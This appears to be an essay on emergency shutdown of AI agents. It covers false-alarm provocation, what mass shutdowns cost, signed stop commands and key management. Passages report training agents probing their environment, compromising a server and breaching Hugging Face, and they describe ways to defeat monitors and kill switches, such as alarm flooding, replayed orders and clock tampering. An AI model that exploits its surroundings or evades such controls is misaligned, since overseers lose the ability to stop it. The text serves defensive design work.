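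Letting unreviewed activities continue would prevent the outage but create a worse problem. The attacker could hide one real alarm among 99 false ones, and the dangerous agent would probably keep running while the reviewers worked through them.

### The case for pausing by default

The strongest evidence for pausing comes from OpenAI's failure to pause before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company told Axios that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is OpenAI's own judgement in hindsight, but there were earlier signs. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists two that involved Artifactory, a server that stores software packages. In May, agents used it in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging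 Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed. Stopping to investigate any of these signs would have taken some research time, a small loss compared with a break-in at another company.

Human review can also be too slow. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender isolated the affected computer 128 seconds after first detecting the intrusion. The attacker was already trying to fetch more malicious software, and a half-hour review would have taken about fourteen times as long. The example is a vendor's showcase, not a trial, but a human reviewer would plausibly have acted too late. When CSO Online asked about Enriquez's paper, Microsoft declined to comment on it and said customers should leave automatic disruption switched on.

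Whether an unreviewed alarm should lead to a pause depends on how often such alarms are real. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm of letting a real danger continue and *C* the harm of a needless pause. Pausing is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If half the alarms are real, pausing is better whenever the danger would do more harm than the pause. If one in 100 is real, the danger has to be more than 99 times as harmful. An attacker can easily lower *p* by flooding the system with false alarms. Pausing by default is therefore easier to defend in a research laboratory, where outsiders have few ways to raise alarms, than for a payments agent that reads invoices from anyone.

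### Making provocation less rewarding

One remedy is to require evidence from a second, independent source before a broad stop. The invoice monitor's alarm might suspend the payments agent only if the bank also reported something odd about the accounts. Suppose each source catches 90% of real dangers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless sessions, independently of the other. Requiring both cuts false stops to 0.04% of harmless sessions, but also cuts the share of real dangers caught to 81%.

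Alarm sources are hard to keep independent when an attacker is trying to trigger them together. At QNET, two detection engines reacted within the same second, but both were monitoring the same computer, so an attacker who imitates an intrusion there may well trigger both. The second source should depend on something the attacker can't easily influence.

A company can also protect the assets it needs for recovery by excluding them from automatic action. Microsoft told CSO Online that Defender customers can exclude chosen users and devices, but advised them to do so selectively. Excluding the administrator might have kept Enriquez's test network recoverable, but the automatic defence could not then have acted against the most powerful account, which was reportedly the kind the attackers used at Stryker. A middle option is to limit what a compromised asset can do without switching it off. Microsoft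 says that for critical machines Defender uses specific blocking mechanisms, which are meant to stop an attack from spreading while avoiding lost productivity.

The remedy with the fewest drawbacks is probably a narrow first response. At QNET, Defender isolated one computer, kept its link to the security service open and set the isolation to end automatically. If such a decision is wrong, one employee loses part of a day's work. Several narrow stops can still add up to a broad one, as they did for Enriquez's 18 users, unless a cap limits how many take effect without a person's approval.

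According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI is also working on graduated responses and eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. This would remove the wait for reviewers, but 100 convincing false alarms about severe problems would then stop 100 activities, 18 of which the six reviewers would have saved.

For the payments agent, a narrow response could hold only the invoices with changed bank details and let the agent pay the rest. If an intruder really had taken over the agent, he could still misuse it in other ways until the analyst ordered a full stop. But an attacker who sent a dozen suspicious invoices to provoke a shutdown would delay only those invoices.

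## What a false mass shutdown costs markets and operations

If a supplier provokes a hold on a dozen invoices, the manufacturer loses a few hours of clerical work. A false stop that reaches thousands of machines at once can increase the loss per machine as well as the total. In *Who Controls the off Switch?*, Anderson and Fuloria (2010) examined this danger in smart electricity meters, when utilities in Europe and the United States were starting to install hundreds of millions of them.

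### A remote off switch in every home

The meters contained a switch that let the utility cut off a customer remotely. Its main purpose was to move people who had fallen behind on their bills to prepayment, which otherwise took court orders and home visits. Utilities also expected to use it for rolling power cuts during shortages and for cheaper tariffs for customers who accept interruptions.

Anderson and Fuloria argued that the remote off switch in smart meters gave attackers a strategic weapon. Electricity is the ideal target in an attack on a country, because almost everything else soon stops without it. Before smart meters, an attacker had to hit power stations, substations or transmission lines, which were increasingly well defended. With smart meters, he could instead take over the central system that sends commands to the meters and switch off homes directly.

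In Anderson and Fuloria's worst case, the attacker also changes the meters' cryptographic keys, so the utility can't switch the power back on. Householders and electricians then bypass the meters by hand. Millions of homes have no power for days, some for weeks, and people die of cold, failed medical equipment or electrocution. The attacker might be a hostile state, a terrorist group, environmental activists, an extortionist or a disgruntled former employee. Anderson and Fuloria didn't estimate how likely any of this was. Most of the harm comes from the blocked restart, since a power cut that the utility could reverse in ten minutes would probably do little lasting damage.

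Giving every household an emergency "on" switch looks like the obvious remedy. They thought it wasn't enough, because people could use the same switch to steal electricity. They discussed several partial safeguards instead:

- **Notice.** A meter would warn the customer and wait perhaps 14 days before moving to prepayment, so an attack that used this command would become obvious before it took effect. Many prepayment meters also have a reserve of about 20 kWh, which the customer can release with a button.
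- **Higher prices instead of cut-offs.** In a shortage, the company would raise a customer's price from, say, 15p to 150p per kWh for two hours. Homes with batteries would switch to them, and the company would have little need for a compulsory off switch.
- **Shared control.** If an attacker stole one company's signing key, another company could take over its meters and restore the supply. To stop attackers from abusing this route, a takeover would need the agreement of two companies, or of a company and the regulator.
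- **A limit on takeovers.** The regulator's key could sit in equipment that normally allows only a few thousand takeovers a day.
- **Backup keys.** Each meter would recognise a second key, which might stay in a bank vault until the regulator persuaded a court to release it.
- **Simpler and more varied software.** A restricted language for writing tariffs would limit the damage from a faulty or malicious one. Differences between makes of meter and companies' systems might keep one error from reaching every home.
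- **Preparation for recovery.** Companies would plan for testing, rollback, key recovery and manual override, publish their designs for review, and analyse every denial-of-service attack they could think of.

The authors pointed out gaps in their list. Fourteen days' notice doesn't work for commands that must take effect immediately in a shortage. A command that sets an extremely high price can also use up a customer's prepaid credit, cutting off the supply without the off switch.

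The limit on takeovers would also slow a real rescue. At 5,000 takeovers a day, rescuing all four million customers of the example company would take 800 days. The regulator would have to lift the limit in a real emergency, so an attacker might try to create an emergency to get it lifted.

### Why the losses do more than add up

Anderson and Fuloria noted that an internet provider can recover from 100 disabled routers with a few hours of technicians' work, while the same fault in 8 million electricity meters would be catastrophic. This is partly because repair capacity is limited. If staff can check and restart *r* agents an hour, the last of *N* stopped agents waits *N*/*r* hours, and together they lose about *N*²/(2*r*) hours. At ten restarts an hour, 10 agents lose between 5 and 6 hours in total, while 1,000 agents lose about 50,000 hours, roughly 9,000 times as much.

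Spare capacity also hides the effect of losing a single agent. If a company has ten agents that can each process one batch of invoices an hour, and eight batches arrive every hour, it can lose one or two agents without falling behind. If it loses eight, it falls behind by six batches an hour. After three hours it has a backlog of 18 batches, and because the full team can clear only two extra batches an hour, catching up takes another nine hours.

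Ordinary reliability figures do not measure the risk of a mass shutdown. If each of the ten agents is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least eight are down at once is less than one in 200 trillion. That calculation does not apply when the agents share a shutdown switch, because one false order stops all of them.

The agents may also depend on the same infrastructure as the systems meant to replace them. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* warns that trading systems, settlement, risk calculations and market data may share infrastructure, so shutting down a data centre to stop one AI system could interrupt all of them. It recommends mapping these dependencies beforehand so that operators can isolate one workload without disabling the rest.

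### The kill functions that trading rules require

For years, financial regulators have required trading firms to have something close to a kill switch. They wrote these rules for trading algorithms, so applying them to AI agents in general is an extrapolation.

In the European Union, Article 12 of the rules known as RTS 6 requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

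The European Securities and Markets Authority explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders, though the firm doesn't need one physical button connected to every system. If a firm does have one central button, it should come with gradual procedures that limit the risk of disorderly markets. Trading venues need a kill function too. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), in the FCA Handbook, a venue uses it when a member asks because the member can't delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

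The American Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look erroneous or duplicated, but it doesn't mention a kill switch. Brokers must keep these controls under their direct and exclusive control, though they may delegate some to another broker.

Such limits can still act as a kill switch, because anyone who can set a firm's capital limit to zero can stop it trading, much as a high enough tariff can cut off a home with a prepaid meter. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists poor control over changes to limits during the day among firms' failings, including not requiring approval for those changes.

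### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The strongest case for these functions is the failure at Knight Capital, a large US broker, on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers in the firm's order router. That server still had old, defective code, which the new orders activated. The code kept sending orders to the market without registering that customers' orders had already been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

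Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Its main risk monitor didn't send automatic alerts or block orders, and the staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair the router while it was still trading. One attempt removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there as well.

If the loss grew steadily, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. A kill function cancels only unexecuted orders, so it would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made. Still, stopping the router unnecessarily would have cost Knight much less than failing to stop it when needed.

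Knight's faulty router accounted for about 1% of all trading in listed US shares, or a little more, so stopping it would have had little effect on the rest of the market. Stopping the whole firm would have been more disruptive, because Knight generally accounted for about 10% of that trading.

Two months later the SEC, the US securities regulator, held a meeting on such failures. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012) reported that the brokerage and exchange experts generally supported kill switches but worried that they would go off too easily. Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, said he would not want market makers or exchanges to cut his firm off automatically, because this would destabilise the market. He preferred that people talk first in some cases. Talking first is a reasonable precaution against a false alarm,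 but Knight would have lost about $100 million during a ten-minute conversation.

The SEC's chairman asked whether a blunter but simpler switch might be better. According to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, the panellists agreed that simplicity mattered but wanted several layers and thresholds to prevent the switch from being used at the wrong time.

### Eight of ten market makers

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell at prices it quotes. A market's depth is the quantity that traders can buy or sell near the current price. A simplified example shows what happens when many market makers stop together.

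Suppose ten equal market makers trade a share priced at $100. Each can absorb 1,000 shares for every cent the price moves, so their combined depth *D* is 10,000 shares per cent. If the price moves in proportion to the size of an order (linear impact), an order for *Q* shares moves it by *Q*/*D* cents, so a sale of 20,000 shares lowers the price by 2 cents. If a false stop removes eight of the ten market makers, depth falls to 2,000 shares per cent and the same sale lowers the price by 10 cents.

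Stopping a fraction *f* of the market makers multiplies the price move by 1/(1 − *f*). Losing one of the ten makes the move about 11% larger, losing five doubles it, and losing nine makes it ten times as large, so each further loss increases the move by more than the last.

Someone who knew about the stop in advance could profit from it. Suppose he holds contracts on a million shares that pay him for any fall in the share price, measured at a set time. Selling 20,000 shares just before that time would earn him $20,000 on the contracts in the normal market, but $100,000 after the stop. The sale would cost him only about $1,000 in worse prices. Selling the shares and buying them back would work less well, because in a thin market his purchases would push the price up as sharply as his sales had pushed it down. A dishonest owner of one of the two surviving market makers could profit without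 guessing the direction of the price, by charging more for each trade while most of his competitors were absent.

Other traders would offset some of this, because wider gaps between buying and selling prices make it more profitable to offer trades. If new offers replaced half of the lost depth, the sale would move the price by about 3.3 cents instead of 10. Regulators could also look for people who took unusual positions shortly before the shutdown.

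A real outage suggests that these offsets can be strong. On 3 May 2023, a configuration error prevented registered market makers from sending orders to Euronext, a European exchange, for just over three hours. Pugh reports in *Markets without makers* that the quantity available at the best prices fell to less than two-thirds of its usual level. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened by almost 14%, and for a €10,000 order the gap was about 35% wider than usual. These changes are far smaller than a fivefold effect. The figures come from *Markets Without Market Makers* (2024), a study by FIA EPTA, a trade association of market-making firms. The association has an interest in showing how much markets need its members, so the figures are unlikely to understate the damage.

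But Euronext's market makers could still trade elsewhere, and some customers followed them to other exchanges. A false shutdown that disabled the market makers themselves would remove them from every exchange at once and leave them holding shares they could no longer sell or hedge.

Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move, are another defence. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks large US companies, fell to about a quarter of their morning level. An exchange then automatically paused trading in a related future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased after the pause and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. But a 10-cent fall in a $100 share would be far too small to trigger most circuit breakers. *Circuit breakers and market runs* also cites anecdotal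 evidence that badly chosen thresholds may cause the panic they are meant to contain, probably because traders hurry to sell before the halt.

A linear estimate of price impact can also understate the danger, because once the last serious offer to buy is gone, the price can fall to whatever placeholder quote remains. When market makers withdrew in 2010, some orders reached these "stub quotes", which were so far from the market that nobody expected to trade at them. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* lists this among the regulators' lessons.

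The attack described here is hypothetical. A-Team Insight's discussion of AI kill switches in capital markets warns about blunt shutdowns but gives no example of anyone causing one for profit. In the closest reported case, the Wikipedia user who stopped Tom, the Claude-based agent, with Anthropic's refusal string affected only that agent and no market. The Euronext outage and Stryker's experience with stolen authority show that the separate parts of such an attack are possible, but not how likely anyone is to combine them.

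### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

An accident on 19 July 2024 shows how losing many systems at once affects ordinary operations. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, sent out a faulty update that crashed the computers that received it. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction. Staff had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete a file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed its recovery key.

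Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks around the world still had to suspend services, because so many large organisations used the same software and lost many of their computers within about an hour. Ten days later, CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its Windows installations were running again.

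Delta Air Lines had one of the slowest recoveries. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at around $500 million. Delta said its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the number of changes, so crews and aircraft stayed in the wrong places even after its computers were working again. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's systems for the delay, and other US airlines recovered sooner. Either way, the faulty update was available for 78 minutes, and most of Delta's cancellations came from the backlog that followed.

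An attacker might have done more damage, because CrowdStrike wanted to withdraw the update and still controlled its own systems, while an attacker would try to lock the company out of them. But a mass shutdown of AI agents might do less damage than the crash did, because designers can decide in advance how an agent stops, which nobody had done for the computers that crashed.

### Paused, terminated, revoked or erased

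The choice of safe state largely determines how much harm a false stop does. A paused agent keeps its memory, its place in the task and its credentials, so staff can let it continue almost immediately. They have to restart a terminated agent from saved records and rebuild an erased one from backups. If an agent's credentials were revoked, somebody must issue new ones and check what they allow.

The table gives invented working times for a company with 1,000 agents and ten people restarting them around the clock.

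| Safe state | Work per agent | Time to restart all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 1 minute | Under 2 hours |
| Terminated | 10 minutes | About 17 hours |
| Credentials revoked | 30 minutes | 50 hours |
| Erased | 4 hours | 400 hours |

Automation would shorten all of these times, provided that the false stop hadn't disabled the automation too.

The shutdown states that do the least harm in a false alarm also give the least protection against a real intruder. A paused agent still has working credentials, and someone who has broken into the system that runs it may be able to copy them or resume the agent. Revoking the credentials removes that risk. A sensible compromise is to pause first and revoke if an investigation confirms the danger, or if nobody can rule it out within a set time. This gives a real intruder a little longer, so an agent that can move large sums may need its credentials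 revoked immediately. Erasing an agent is rarely justified as an emergency stop, because it also destroys evidence of what happened.

### Half-finished work

The manufacturer's payments agent might stop after telling the bank to pay a supplier but before recording the payment. Once restarted, it will pay twice if it relies on its own records, and it will leave some suppliers unpaid if it assumes that every unfinished payment went through. One stopped agent leaves perhaps a handful of such cases, which a clerk can settle by telephone. If a thousand agents stop at once, they may leave several thousand cases, and the bank's staff will be answering calls from every affected customer on the same morning.

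Payment systems commonly give each payment a unique reference before sending it, and the bank refuses any reference it has already processed. The agent can then safely resend a payment that may not have gone through. Actions such as e-mailing a customer or placing a telephone order have no such check, so the agent needs to record each one before starting it. Staff then know which actions to investigate.

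A-Team Insight recommends freezing task queues as well as revoking credentials. Freezing the queues preserves the work for inspection, but delays legitimate payments that have deadlines.

Traders face the same difficulty after a stock exchange outage, since they need to know which of their orders went through before they can safely trade again. In FIA's *Exchange outages highlight need for stronger action on market outage protocols* (2025), three industry associations ask exchanges to provide accurate and consistent information on orders and trades. A company restarting its agents needs similar information from every bank, supplier and software service its agents were using.

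### Falling back and starting again

While the agents are down, something else has to do the urgent work. Stryker's sales staff took orders by hand, but a company that has relied on agents for years may no longer have enough people who know how to do the work themselves. If the payments agents normally handle 2,000 invoices a day and the clerks can manage 300, the company should decide in advance which 300 to pay first, with wages and medical supplies ahead of office furniture.

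A second group of agents could provide more capacity if it used a separate identity system and was not covered by the first group's stop command. Ideally it would also use a different model, because a genuine fault in the first group might otherwise affect both. Keeping this reserve costs money every day, and an attacker who takes control of it can do damage while the main agents are stopped.

Restarting all the agents at once can cause a second outage. A thousand agents logging in within the same minute may overload the identity system, and all of them would then start on the same backlog. The company could restart one agent first, then ten, then 100, then the remaining 889. Half an hour of checks after each of the first three groups would add an hour and a half. If the original cause is still present, staff are likely to find it while only a few agents are exposed. After a government-ordered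 shutdown, the company may also have to meet legal conditions before resuming.

A fixed schedule will still be too slow for some services. An operator would probably restart a hospital's medication system before a sales agent, and might accept fewer checks because patients are waiting. It makes sense to set these priorities before an emergency, when nobody is under pressure to claim that their system is most urgent.

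### Practising the stop and the restart

Homeland Security Newswire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they are inactive and can no longer reach any system. Organisations would run the drill with agents working as a team, and withhold system access until the agents pass. The proposal covers testing whether agents stop when ordered well, but doesn't cover returning them to service.

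A fuller drill would continue until the backlog was gone. At the manufacturer, staff would stop the payments agents on a quiet morning, count the actions that continued after the order, process urgent invoices by hand and then restart in stages. They would measure how long work took to return to its normal rate and how many payments nobody could account for. Some drills should begin with a false alarm that looks real, so that the team also practises recognising one.

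A careless drill can cause the kind of loss it is meant to prevent. In October 2011 Knight Capital used artificial data in a weekend test of its disaster recovery. One of its trading desks kept using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system involved. But the SEC found that it had not asked more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, as its order router did ten months later.

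## Signed shutdown commands

A forged stop order does almost no harm if the receiving system rejects it. To do that, the system has to check whether each order came from the company's own console, usually by verifying a digital signature.

### How a signature works

The signer has two mathematically linked keys. She keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone who may need to check her orders. Her software uses the private key and the text of an order to compute a signature, which is a long number sent with the order. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. Nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the private key, and if even one character of the order is changed, the old signature no longer matches.

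In RSA, a common signing method, the software first reduces the order to a number *h*, called a hash, which in practice is different for every text. The public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third, *d*. The signature *s* is the remainder when *h*<sup>*d*</sup> is divided by *n*. The receiver divides *s*<sup>*e*</sup> by *n* and accepts the order if the remainder is *h*.

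Suppose *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7 and the order's hash is 4. Dividing 4<sup>7</sup>, or 16,384, by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, which is the signature. The receiver divides 16<sup>3</sup>, or 4,096, by 33, gets a remainder of 4, and accepts the order. If somebody altered the order so that its hash became 5, the check would still give 4 and the receiver would reject it. Anyone could work out *d* from an *n* as small as 33, but real keys use an *n* of 600 digits or more.

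### One order, field by field

Suppose the manufacturer's analyst decides to suspend the payments agent. Her console might send this order:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Security desk console |
| Target | European accounts fleet, payments agent |
| Action | Suspend |
| Reason | Eleven invoices with changed bank details |
| Time issued | 09:14:00 |
| Expiry | 09:16:00 |
| Unique number | 5820193764 |
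| Signature | Calculated from all the fields above |

The signature has to cover every other field in the command. If it left out the target, an attacker could take a genuine command for one agent and replace that agent's name with another's.

The receiver then makes six checks:

1. It looks up the issuer on its own list of permitted issuers and takes the public key from there. If it trusted a key that came with the message, a forger could send his own.
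2. It checks the signature, which defeats forgery and alteration. This comes early because the receiver can't rely on the other fields until it knows they are genuine.
3. It checks that the target belongs to its own fleet. This defeats redirection, in which an attacker copies a genuine order, perhaps from a drill on a test fleet, and delivers it to the live one.
4. It compares the expiry time with its clock, which defeats the replay of old orders.
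5. It checks that it hasn't seen the unique number before, which defeats replay within the two minutes. It can forget each number once the order has expired.
6. It checks that this issuer may take this action against this target. The analyst's key might be good for suspending an agent but not for erasing one.

A replayed stop order has no effect while the agent is still stopped, but it can shut the agent down again after a restart. An attacker could also replay a restart order to put a dangerous agent back into service, so restart orders need the same checks as stop orders.

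### Formats that could carry the order

The closest existing format is a draft for managing user accounts. Many people log in to outside services through an identity provider, a system that vouches for them. *OpenID Provider Commands 1.0* (Hardt and McGuinness, 2025) proposes a way for the provider to order such a service to suspend, restore or delete an account. Hardt and McGuinness's command has all the fields in the example except a reason. They require a signature to prevent denial of service. They also advise that a command expire within two minutes, so that nobody can replay a captured one.

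The draft's `suspend_tenant` command tells a service to suspend all of an organisation's active accounts. The service reports on each account, then gives a total. If a company's agents had accounts of this kind, one message would stop them all. However, the draft doesn't mention AI agents, and services don't have to support the command.

Security Event Tokens are an older and more established format. Hunt, Jones and colleagues (2018), in the internet standard *Security Event Token (SET)*, define them as statements of fact, for example that a provider has disabled an account. They write that security events "are not commands issued between parties", and the recipient decides what action to take, if any. They advise against giving a token an expiry time because it reports something that has already happened. A signature is optional if something else protects the message, such as an encrypted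 connection, and one of their examples has an empty signature. A receiver of stop orders should refuse unsigned tokens, since the connection protects a message only until it reaches a queue or gateway.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events that such tokens can report. The `session-revoked` event reports that a login session is no longer valid. It can identify a single session, or every session that matches a combination of user, device and organisation. It can also include a reason and indicate whether a person or an automatic policy caused the revocation. The profile covers "human or robotic users", so it could apply to an AI agent with little reinterpretation. However, the event reports a fact and does not command an action, so a company that wanted to use it as a kill switch would need recipients to agree always to act on it.

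A notice that reports a fact is safer against replay than a command. For example, a notice that session 4471 has ended stays true, and repeating it does nothing to session 4472. A company could protect commands in the same way by giving an agent a new identity after every stop and addressing commands to that identity instead of the agent's name. The analyst would then need an up-to-date list of identities, or her command might miss the running agent.

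### Proposals for AI agents

Several people have proposed ways to revoke AI agents' permissions, some of which use signatures. *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (AEGIS, 2026), a self-published draft, describes a switch that can stop one session, one agent or every agent acting for a given person or organisation. The stop must take effect everywhere within 60 seconds. AEGIS acknowledges that an attacker could use the switch to deny service, so it limits the switch to authorised people and suggests that someone senior confirm the stop.

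The sample command in the AEGIS draft gives the target, the person authorising the stop, the reason and the time. It has no signature, expiry, unique number or named receiver. Other parts of a real system might supply these, but somebody who recorded the command as printed could send it again. The replacement agent in the example keeps the old agent's name, so resending the command would presumably stop the replacement too.

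*Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular permission for an agent's action no longer holds. A receiver can verify the statement offline, which helps if the issuer's servers are down. In *Mandato* (2026), a supervisor or the person or organisation that the agent works for signs the revocation, and the system sends it to every point that checks the agent's actions. *Securing the MCP, Part Two* (Graham, 2026) uses the shared-signals system that includes `session-revoked` as a kill switch at an agent's tool server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used way of connecting models to tools.

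These are early proposals. Schrock's is an individual draft that the internet's standards body has not endorsed, and AEGIS's is version 0.1. Current practice seems to be far behind them. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or replay protection. Sharif is promoting a remedy for this, and the survey covered tool servers, not shutdown systems. But a company that sent stop orders through such a server would have to add all these protections itself.

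### Storing and replacing the keys

Anyone who copies the private key can sign any command, so the system's security depends on keeping that key secret. Hardt and McGuinness have providers sign commands with the same keys they use to vouch for ordinary logins. This makes the scheme easy to adopt, but those keys are in use all day, and anyone who stole one could also suspend every account.

The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, separates the keys by role. The root role signs the list of keys the other roles may use. The targets role signs the list of files a computer may trust, and the snapshot role records which versions of those lists belong together. The timestamp role regularly signs a short statement of what is current, so that a computer can detect if somebody keeps sending it old information. Each role can require a minimum number of signatures, called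 a threshold. The timestamp key has to be online because an automatic process uses it, but a thief can do little with it. The other three roles' keys should stay offline. Uptane uses the same separation for software updates in vehicles.

Neither scheme deals with stopping agents, but the same separation of keys would work well for it. An offline root key could sign the list of who may stop what. The analyst's console could hold a key that suspends one agent at a time, while a separate, less accessible key would stop the whole fleet. Keeping keys offline is less suitable for stop orders, because a software update can usually wait until someone has opened the safe, but a stop order often can't. A reasonable alternative is a hardware security module, a device that signs orders but doesn't let anyone copy the key. An intruder at the console could still use it to sign orders, but only until staff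 cut off the intruder's access.

Companies also have to replace keys, either on a schedule or after a theft. In The Update Framework, enough holders of both the old and the new root keys must sign a new numbered list of keys. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, version 2 needs at least two from the old keys and three from the new. A computer that has been off for a year goes through the missed versions in order, using the keys in each list to check the next.

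The company revokes a stolen stop key by publishing a new list of valid keys that omits it. An attacker who controls the distribution channel can withhold the new list, but only until the old one expires. If he steals enough root keys, he can publish a list that contains only his own keys and lock the company out, much as in the worst case for smart meters. The Update Framework calls safe recovery from such a theft "nearly impossible" and relies on making the theft very unlikely.

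### Wrong clocks

An expiry time works only if the sender's and receiver's clocks roughly agree. If the analyst's order lasts 120 seconds and takes 5 seconds to arrive, the receiver's clock can be up to 115 seconds fast. If the clock is three minutes fast, the receiver rejects every such order as expired, and the payments agent keeps running. Someone who can tamper with the time source can block the kill switch without access to a signing key. A slow clock keeps orders valid for longer than intended, but the unique number still prevents replay if the receiver stores it until its clock passes the expiry time.

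A tolerance of a minute or so would cover ordinary clock drift. A receiver should also raise an alarm when its clock disagrees with a second source, because otherwise the fault might go unnoticed until an emergency.

Hunt and colleagues warn that clock differences also make timestamps unreliable for ordering messages. If a suspend order and a later resume order arrive the wrong way round, the agent ends up suspended when it should be running. If orders were numbered with a counter instead, the receiver would accept only an order with a higher number than the last one it saw. But an attacker who briefly got hold of a key could send an order numbered one billion, and the receiver would then reject genuine orders as old. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack, and recovers from it by deleting the stored version numbers when the affected keys change.

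### When the receiver can't verify an order

An order with a bad signature should not stop the agent. Otherwise, anyone could stop agents by sending invalid orders, leaving the company in the same position as the Polish railway. The receiver should discard the order, alert someone and report the error to the console. Hardt and McGuinness define separate replies for an invalid command and an unknown issuer, so the analyst would know whether to send a new order or look for a problem with the keys.

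The proposals for AI agents recommend that checks "fail closed", but this can either stop an agent or leave it running. In *Mandato*, the component that checks an agent's actions refuses them if its revocation information is too old, so the agent stops. Schrock applies fail-closed checks to the revocation statement itself. If a statement fails them and the receiver ignores it, the agent presumably keeps its permission and continues. A specification that requires a check to fail closed should therefore also define what happens to the agent.

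An expired key list leaves more doubt than a bad signature does. If the signature is correct but the receiver's list of keys expired last night because nobody renewed it, the command probably comes from the analyst, but it might come from a thief using a key that the company has since revoked. Pausing that one agent and calling someone seems sensible, because a mistaken pause is easy to undo. Erasing the agent or stopping the fleet should wait until the receiver has a current list.

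Accepting a command is also different from carrying it out, a distinction made in the title of *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), a paper on gateways between agents and tools. Under Hardt and McGuinness's draft, a service can acknowledge some commands immediately and report the result later. The analyst's screen should show the agent as stopped only after that report arrives.

### Does checking take too long?

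An ordinary processor verifies a signature in well under a millisecond, so the calculation itself is not a good reason for people who want a fast emergency stop to object to signed commands. By comparison, OpenAI's Control Room may need 35 seconds to take effect, and staff took two and a half hours to stop the September run. Even at Knight Capital, which lost about $10 million a minute, a full millisecond's delay would have cost less than $200.

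A few systems work on that timescale. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. But Sentry monitors the agent locally and apparently acts on what it detects, so it doesn't need to wait for a signed command from elsewhere.

The objection that signing delays a shutdown is much stronger when it concerns the people involved. An analyst who needs 40 seconds to find her security token and log in takes 40,000 times as long as the signature check. If the only key is in a safe across town, the stop might take an hour. To reduce the delay, the company can have her log in at the start of her shift and confirm each stop with one touch. Staying logged in makes an unattended console more dangerous, which is another reason to limit what her key can do.

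Wrongly rejected orders are probably a bigger problem than delay. An expired key or a wrong clock can completely block a genuine stop order, which would not happen in an unsigned system. The company can find most such faults by sending a harmless signed order along the same path every day. Hardt and McGuinness's audit command, which retrieves an account's state without changing it, would work for this test.

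### A genuine signature on a malicious order

An order passes all six checks if an intruder sends it from the analyst's own console, much as the attackers at Stryker reportedly used an administrator's account. Signatures still help somewhat, because they show which key issued the order, so staff know which one to revoke before restarting. The sixth check also limits the damage, since a key that can only suspend the payments agent can't erase it or stop anything else. The Update Framework similarly holds that once an attacker has stolen enough keys to sign, a designer can at best limit how many users he affects. Requiring signatures from two people would make the theft harder, but both people would be needed in an emergency.

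### Stop buttons that need no signature

Factory machines have red emergency stop buttons that anyone can press. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, a single human action triggers the stop, which must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. The stop stays engaged until a person resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. A password would require more than one action, and the person who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the rollers may not know it.

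An emergency stop button is safe without a signature because an attacker has to walk up to it, where other people may see him, and can stop only the equipment it is wired to. The Polish radio-stop system and the crane controls lost this protection because they used unauthenticated radio signals, which an attacker could send from a distance.

The manufacturer could have a button of this kind in its accounts office that physically cuts the payments agent's connection to the bank. It would work even if the keys had expired, the clocks were wrong or an intruder had taken over the console, and nobody could undo it over the network. The agent would keep running in a data centre, perhaps on machines shared with other customers, so staff would still have to suspend it with a signed order. A malicious visitor could press the button, but he would hold up only one office's payments until a clerk reset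 it. If the button instead sent a message that stopped every agent in the company, he could do far more damage, so that message should need a signature like any other.

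## Dual control and the choice of quorum

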